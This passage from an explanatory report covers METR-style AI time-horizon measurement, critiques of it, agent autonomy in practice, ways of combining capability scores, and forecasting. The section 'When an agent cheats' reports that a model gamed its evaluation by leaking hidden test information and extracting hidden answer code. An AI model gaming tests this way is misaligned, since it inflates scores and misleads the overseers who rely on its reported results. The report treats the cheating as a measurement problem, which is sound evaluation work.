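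2. **Run the agent on the same tasks.** It makes six independent attempts at each one, and a program scores them. People then review any attempts that look like cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
4. **Read off the 50 percent point.** The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the time horizon.

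The curve has this formula:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and t is the time a human takes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

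For a small example, suppose four people try a task. Three finish, in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, and one gives up after two hours. The method leaves out the failure, so the human time is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45, or 30 minutes. An agent then succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds have fallen from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, which is a factor of 16. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, so each doubling halves the odds:

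| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The agent's 50 percent time horizon is two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task, and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. With hundreds of tasks of many lengths, no curve passes through every result, so METR uses the logistic curve that fits best. Unlike the constant-failure-rate model, the logistic curve involves no assumption about when during a task an agent goes wrong.

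### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code in one go and need to look up less.

Adding up short jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

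The "50 percent" is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again would help only with the mixed group, so an employer would gain more from learning which tasks belong to which group.

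METR compares the people in the baseline to new hires or freelance contractors, who are skilled but new to the work. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score.

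### From four minutes to a work week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates below show how much it has grown since GPT-4. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for the older models may differ a little.

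| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

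The intervals widen because the models were failing fewer and fewer of the tasks. Finding the task length at which the success rate drops to half requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the collection had few very long ones. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

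METR had tried to prevent this problem in January by enlarging the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That helped, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new collection also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so much of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

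METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Models went from failing hour-long tasks to completing day-long ones within about two years, so the upward trend is hardly in doubt. The length of the longest tasks is much less certain, because the times people would need for the new tasks are mostly expert estimates.

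### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated each task's difficulty for AI using item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to work out how hard a question is from who gets it right. It then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

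Over most of the range, tasks became steadily harder for the models with the logarithm of the time people needed, as METR assumes. But difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took people 25 minutes was, on average, little harder for the models than one that took three.

If all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them would fail most of them and have a horizon of around 2 minutes. A slightly better model would pass most of them and have a horizon of around 30 minutes. The chart would show nearly four doublings for a small improvement. This is why Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

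When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could flatten, the curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, so the finding is a reason to distrust the size of some jumps in 2023 and 2024. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the estimates for recent models hardly change. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

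They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well, while its values in hours seem less reliable. This matters more for longer tasks, because the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become steeper beyond the about 30 hours that the older collection covered, and a straight-line fit would not show the change.

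The time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time correlated weakly with AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted little about AI success across a broad range of work tasks. For a job like handling complaints, a tester might need another scale, such as how many people an agent has to satisfy.

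### What if the human times are wrong?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published under a pseudonym in late November, examined how much errors in the human times affect the results. METR's calculation treats each time as exact, even when it comes from only a few people or an expert's guess. The reanalysis included that uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and doubling times.

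The horizons are sensitive to who was timed and to how failed human attempts are treated. If everyone METR timed was slower than a typical expert, by about as much as one professional usually differs from another, every horizon would be too long by a factor of 2.3. Every horizon would be too short by the same factor if they were all faster by that much, so a reported 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Taking account of failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In the worked example, the person who gave up after two hours is evidence that the task is harder than 30 minutes suggests, so an agent that completes it should be credited with a longer task.

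The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If three successive models have measured horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours and the true values are all 2.3 times as long, the true horizons are 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which also double at each step.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. The reanalysis could not test for one because METR has not released the necessary data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, in which case the human times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. A model with a measured horizon of eight hours might then be able to do work that takes a typical expert 16 hours, while a measured horizon of one hour would still be correct. Between those two measurements,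 the horizon would have doubled four times instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

A factor of 2.3 matters a great deal for a claim that a machine can now do a week's work alone, because it is the difference between a week and two days. It matters much less for judging whether agents are improving quickly.

### When an agent cheats

An automatic score can also mislead when nobody watches the agent work. METR (2026) started to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

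The time horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. METR adds that the wording of the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

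An employer can more easily decide to count runs in which the agent cheats as failures. An agent that finishes a week-long job by fooling the test hasn't saved anyone a week of work, and someone has to inspect its later work more closely. The cheating is also a minor form of goal-setting, since the model replaced its assigned goal with the easier goal of getting a high score.

### Unaided work inside AI companies

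Evidence from real work comes from less tidy tasks than METR's. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 how often its agents completed research tasks from its own staff without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March.

That puts the agents' 50 percent point on this work at roughly two to three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's new tasks. The average also combines the very different results mentioned earlier for monitoring training runs (79 percent) and writing the code that serves models (25 percent). A manager with these figures might let a model watch training runs overnight but review every change the same model makes to the serving code.

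OpenAI's numbers are also biased, because its staff choose which tasks to give the agents. People tend to give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress from March to October. People may also have learned to avoid giving agents the kinds of tasks they fail at, which would exaggerate that progress.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at an 80 percent success rate. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap that Ramez Naam, an investor and author, considers large enough to discredit the familiar charts. Faisal gives Naam's figures for the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

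Naam is right, and METR's own page warns, that a horizon on METR's tasks should not be read as the length of job an agent can take over in an office. But the comparison may overstate the gap. Naam derived the longer horizons in it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measuring them. The 80 percent standard is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete, for instance because the instructions leave out a password. METR screens out such tasks, while a busy researcher handing over work does not. If 15 percent of an office's tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. For the agent in the worked example, this would cut the 80 percent horizon from 30 minutes to less than eight, with no change in its ability.

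In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. The most likely explanation is that real tasks depend on knowing what a colleague wants and what the team tried last month. METR deliberately designs its tasks not to require this knowledge, so that they are fair to people new to the work.

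### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of how people work with its coding agent, Claude Code, to measure how much autonomy users allow the agent rather than how much it is capable of. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent.

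Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, these users were moving from approver toward observer. Part of the change may be self-selection, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

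The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex work as on the simplest.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious requests contributed, along with better models.

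Those 45 minutes are not directly comparable with the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, because the first figure is the agent's running time and the second is human working time. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind, while warning that the two measures differ. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it one hour, which is not far from the longest turns. The typical turn was far shorter, but that doesn't show that users granted only a small fraction of the autonomy the model could handle. Many short turns probably came from requests that needed only a minute's work, and a horizon at which half the attempts fail is a poor guide to how long a user should leave the agent unsupervised.

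## Combining the dimensions into one judgement

A system's scores on learning speed, efficiency, creativity, accuracy and autonomy are occasionally enough to determine whether it is better than humans overall. More often, the answer also depends on how far a strength in one dimension can make up for a weakness in another.

### When one system leads on everything

A system is ahead of its rival if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. It needs no formula or common scale, because the tester only has to know how the two compare on each dimension, not how many points of accuracy are worth a dollar.

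*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* reproduces Google's comparison of four models from late 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17, so it ranks higher under any weighting of the benchmarks. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 16, but scored 76.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.1 scored 76.3. That gap, equal to half a problem on a 500-problem test, is the only reason Gemini 3 Pro doesn't also rank above GPT-5.1 under every weighting. A sensible tester would treat such a small gap as a tie.

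Dominance gets rarer as the number of dimensions grows. If two systems are evenly matched and the dimensions are unrelated, the chance that one of them leads on every dimension is 50 percent with two dimensions, about 6 percent with five, and 0.2 percent with ten.

When machines are compared with people, one side is seldom better on every dimension. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median human finisher but cost roughly ten times as much per finished game. Choosing an overall winner there requires deciding how much the number of actions matters compared with money.

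### What an average assumes

Suppose a tester has put all five dimensions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means as good as a skilled professional. A system called Steady scores 60 on everything, and a system called Spiky scores 100 on four dimensions and 10 on the fifth. Neither dominates, and the verdict changes with the formula:

| Summary | How it works | Steady | Spiky |
|---|---|---|---|
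| Arithmetic mean | Add the five scores and divide by 5 | 60 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five scores and take the fifth root | 60 | 63 |
| Harmonic mean | Add up 1/score for each dimension, then divide 5 by the total | 60 | 36 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 60 | 10 |

Steady scores 22 points lower than Spiky on the arithmetic mean but 50 points higher on the minimum. The summaries differ in compensability, the degree to which strength on one dimension can offset weakness on another. In an arithmetic mean, ten points gained on one dimension make up for ten points lost on any other. In a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, so raising Spiky's score of 10 to 20 would offset a drop from 100 to 50 on another dimension. The minimum allows no compensation because it depends only on the lowest score.

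The result also depends on the weights. Spiky keeps the higher arithmetic mean unless its weak dimension carries more than 44 percent of the total weight. Even an unweighted average involves a choice of weights, since it gives every dimension 20 percent.

The scale is another difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring 6 out of 10 when someone else scores 4 doesn't make you 50 percent better at mathematics. It is even harder to equate ten points of creativity with ten points of accuracy.

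Learning speed and efficiency are ratios, and the arithmetic mean of ratios can make either the machine or the person look better, depending on which is the baseline. Suppose a machine does a job at a tenth of a person's cost but needs ten times as much practice to learn it. With the person as the baseline, the machine scores 10 for efficiency and 0.1 for learning speed. The arithmetic mean is 5.05, so the machine looks five times better. With the machine as the baseline, the person scores 0.1 and 10, so the person looks five times better. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which makes it the safer choice for ratios.

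### Averaging over the averages

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that a general intelligence needs competence in every essential faculty, so a summary shouldn't let brilliance at one thing hide failure at another. His measure starts from the generalized mean, a formula that covers all four summaries in the table:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for each score, and p sets the compensability. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞.

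Fourati calculates M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. Steady's curve is flat at 60, so its area score is also 60. Spiky's curve climbs from 36 to 82, but its area score is 61, almost the same as Steady's.

The range of p is still a choice. Fourati stops at −1 because stricter means can fall almost to zero, and at 1 because he considers the arithmetic mean too generous. If he had started at 0, Spiky would have scored 74 and won easily. Averaging over several assumptions about compensability is a reasonable way to report disagreement, but it doesn't show which assumption fits a buyer's intended use.

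### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Fourati applied the measure to the ten-domain profiles in *A Definition of AGI*, where 100 means the level of a well-educated adult:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
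| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **58** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0** | **16** |
| **Area measure** | **7** | **24** |

(Another version of the profile gives GPT-5 a total of 57, because it puts working memory at 40.)

GPT-5 was more than halfway to the level of an educated adult by the arithmetic mean, but less than a quarter of the way there by the area measure.

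These profiles date from 2025, and both models are long outdated. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed no newer profiles. Fourati applied his measure to the 17 benchmarks in Google's comparison, where Gemini 3 Pro had an area score of 67 and an arithmetic mean of 72. But those benchmarks don't test long-term memory storage, the domain that lowered GPT-5's score most, so the 67 doesn't show that models had become better balanced.

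In the same data, the choice of mean can change which real model wins. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a much lower harmonic mean (11 to 17), because of its two worst results. It scored 1.0 percent on a set of very hard contest problems, where Claude scored 1.6, and 3.5 percent on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2. Because the harmonic mean is so sensitive to scores near zero, the 0.6-point gap on the contest problems separated the two harmonic means more than the gap of almost 33 points on the screen test.

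### How much depends on one zero

A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with 0.0001 percent, and GPT-5's score of 16 depends heavily on that constant.

Written as fractions, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

The geometric mean is the tenth root of this product times whatever number stands in for the zero:

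| Number used in place of zero | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% (Fourati's choice) | 16 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 39 | 9 |

Raising the floor to 1 percent also lifts GPT-5's area score from 24 to about 36. GPT-4 has four zeros, so the floor affects it even more. GPT-5's geometric mean is 68 times GPT-4's with Fourati's constant, but about four times GPT-4's with a floor of 1 percent.

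No ordinary test can distinguish a score of 0.0001 percent from a score of 1 percent. On a memory test with 100 questions, one lucky answer would raise GPT-5's score from the floor of 0.0001 percent to 1 percent, which would raise its geometric mean from 16 to 39.

Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30 in memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 61, and the geometric mean rises by 39, to 55. Fourati notes that modest gains in the weakest faculty bring disproportionate gains overall. But more than half of the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first percentage point of the memory score.

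The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the domains. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and zero for culture. The arithmetic mean of those five scores is 80, and the geometric mean is 6. Few people who used GPT-4 would say it had 6 percent of an educated adult's general knowledge. A zero for adapting to unstated rules likewise lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19 or even 5, depending on the weights. Fourati concludes that even 24 is optimistic for GPT-5. The results equally support the conclusion that, with enough subdivisions, almost any system would get a zero somewhere and score close to nothing overall, as would people who can't read music if that were on the list.

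Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to the model's results on an outside benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, and results on an easier one would have matched the 58.

The principle behind the measure could still be right, since a system that forgets everything overnight may be useless for a year-long job, however well it does calculus. But a tester who believes this can set a pass mark for memory instead of relying on a hidden constant.

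In newer systems, it can be unclear what counts as memory. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier messages once they no longer fit in its working text. Some testers would count this as memory storage, and others would count it as a way of making up for poor memory. That decision changes the total by at most 10 points under an arithmetic mean, but it could change nearly all of the total under a geometric mean, because a memory score near zero can pull the whole result close to zero.

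### Letting the scores choose the weights

Statisticians can also use factor analysis to get one number. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, a single score can stand in for the rest, with weights calculated from the data. To find such a score, statisticians take a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why the test scores rise and fall together. In people, the main one is the general factor, *g*.

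Ilić and Gignac (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the differences in scores, a larger share than in people.

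The correlations are this strong partly because of the tests used. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more consistent and correlations higher. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. All 12 tests were also in text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They labeled the factors reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next word). With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. Still, models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). Averaging the two into a single score would hide most of that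 trade-off.

More recent work mostly finds one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 percent of the differences in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Mixing old and new models also inflates the factor. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own benchmark data, where the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests is 0.73.

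In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer checked how much the mixing matters. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90 percent of the differences in scores. It still accounted for 77 percent after he subtracted the general improvement over time, so it doesn't just reflect newer models being better at everything.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four benchmarks, the component's share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but the later group contained only four models.

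Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative once he had subtracted the general factor, which he interprets as specialization beneath that factor. Much of this pattern comes from the subtraction itself. If you subtract a family's average height from each member's height, the differences must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five tests that have nearly equal weights, this effect alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

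### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score for AI models comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that old and new models often have no test in common. The paper gets around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

expected score = σ[slope × (capability − difficulty)]

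The symbol σ (sigma) stands for an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

The paper puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31 percent and GPT-5 should score 79 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

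Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

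Splitting one of the index's benchmarks into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the formula omits speed and price. The index mainly measures accuracy over a wide range of tasks, so it can't serve as a combined measure of the five dimensions.

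Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166. The ratio of 162 to 126 is meaningless because Epoch AI chose the two anchor values for convenience. The scale also has no mark for human performance, so forecasters can use it to follow a trend but not to determine whether any model exceeds people.

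### One ability, or a lot of effort everywhere?

A strong general factor shows that scores move together, but not why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations that would produce about the same benchmark scores. Models may have one deep ability, so that improving it raises scores everywhere. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that all improve because customers want them and developers pay for each one.

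The post's main evidence is the second-largest pattern in Epoch AI's data. Models that score high on it are good at working through computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw this list of strengths and weaknesses recognized it as a description of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not automatically become exceptional at mathematics too. This slightly favors the second explanation, although the pattern was only borderline significant.

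Model size probably contributes to the general factor as well. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, or trained weights. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. If larger models are better at everything, differences in size alone would create a general factor among models, regardless of how they work internally.

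A test unlike anything the models had practiced would be a good way to tell the explanations apart, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to that. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are practically equal on Epoch AI's index, at 161 and 162, but in July 2026 they scored 7.8 and 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may have come from the harness, which suited Sol badly. Even so, anyone predicting the results from the index would have expected similar scores.

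This is also why a factor found in today's models may not hold for a different kind of system. Gasoline cars that accelerate quickly usually have a high top speed too, because a powerful engine provides both. Someone who knew only those cars would see how quickly many electric cars accelerate and overestimate their top speed. Nearly all the systems in these studies are language models that learned from similar text. A system that kept learning on the job, or one built to run a laboratory, could lack the same correlations, and its score on familiar benchmarks would then be a poor guide to its other abilities.

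### Matching the summary to the purpose

An employer who wants output from many separate jobs can use an arithmetic mean over the jobs, with each job weighted by its share of the employer's own workload. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different way of evaluating AI, objects that a total score assumes the test conditions match the conditions of use, which is rarely true for general-purpose systems.

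Averaging makes less sense across the five dimensions, since every job needs some of each. A bookkeeping program that is fast, cheap and inventive but gets only 10 percent of its entries right is worthless, even if, like Spiky, it averages 82. A real quantity that already combines the dimensions is often better. Cost per correct result, for example, combines accuracy and efficiency without weights, and the employer can add the cost of teaching the system the job and supervising it.

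Other jobs fail if the agent is too weak on any one dimension. An agent that runs a remote weather station for a year, for example, has to be accurate, work alone and learn from surprises. For these jobs, the right summary is the lowest score, or a separate pass mark for each dimension if some need to be higher than others. With a pass mark of 50 on every dimension, Steady qualifies and Spiky doesn't.

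The highest score may be the most relevant one for judging danger. Suppose a system scores 100 at breaking into computers and 10 on four other skills. Its arithmetic mean is 28, its geometric mean 16 and its minimum 10, so every summary in this section ranks it far below Steady. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking score. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills, which includes many tests that its general index leaves out.

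Fourati's formula can also pick out a single strength, because M(p) approaches the highest score as p grows. But he only uses values of p up to 1, which give weak scores at least as much influence as strong ones. A low area score is therefore a reason to doubt that a system is general, but it is not evidence that the system is harmless.

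## Forecasting when machines will lead on several dimensions

A capability profile describes a system on the day of the test. To forecast when machines will pass people, a forecaster needs the same measurement for many systems over several years. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Choose a measured series, such as the time horizon.
2. Fit a trend to it.
3. State the human level as a number on the same scale.
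4. Extend the trend to that number, and give a range of dates.
5. List what could break the trend.

The third step can be awkward because not every measure has an obvious target. In a forecasting tournament, the obvious target is the human experts' score. Time horizons are measured in human working time, but people can keep working on a project for years, so the forecaster has to choose a task length, such as a month of human work (about 167 hours, at 2,000 hours a year).

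### From a trend to a date

If the horizon grows at a steady rate, the wait is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The figures reported in November 2026 from Kinniment and colleagues are a longest horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A month of work is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week, which is just over two doublings. If that pace continues, the longest horizon will reach a month in a little over seven months, around July 2027.

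Both inputs are uncertain. Errors in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and the top and bottom rows below show these two cases. The last column uses the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) estimated for 2019 to 2025.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | November 2027 | October 2028 |
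| 40 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 92 hours | February 2027 | May 2027 |

Doubling the current horizon makes the forecast date one doubling time earlier, however distant the target. A longer doubling time lengthens the wait proportionally, so it delays distant targets more. Starting from 40 hours, a year of human work is about 20 months away at the faster rate and 40 months away at the slower one. All these dates are for 50 percent success, and an employer who needs 99 percent would have to wait longer.

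Forecasts also depend on whether progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. If acceleration continues, each doubling will take less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter for this effect in a well-known model can move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

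A trend can also slow when a temporary cause runs out. A developer can raise the share of its computing spent on reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expected the fast doubling to slow in 2026 or 2027, which hadn't happened by November 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the possibility that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount and so gained early progress that it couldn't repeat.

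Task length may stop being a meaningful scale for measuring agents. Cotra argues that month-long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by splitting them among themselves. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

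### Five dimensions at once

Machines will lead on all five dimensions only when a single system passes people on the last of them while still leading on the other four. An accurate model that is expensive to run and a cheap, error-prone one don't meet this standard together.

Machines will usually come to lead on several dimensions together later than on any one of them. Suppose machines are equally likely to pass people on accuracy in 2027 or 2029, and the same is true of cost. The average date for each is 2028. If the two dates are unrelated, three of the four equally likely combinations include a 2029, and in those cases machines don't lead on both until 2029. The average date for leading on both is therefore half a year later than the average for either one.

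Multiplying the probabilities for each dimension gives the correct joint probability only if the dimensions are independent. For example, if each of five independent dimensions has a 50 percent chance of reaching the human level by 2028, the chance that all five do is about 3 percent. But the dimensions aren't independent, because the same things (more computing, better training methods) drive progress on most of them.

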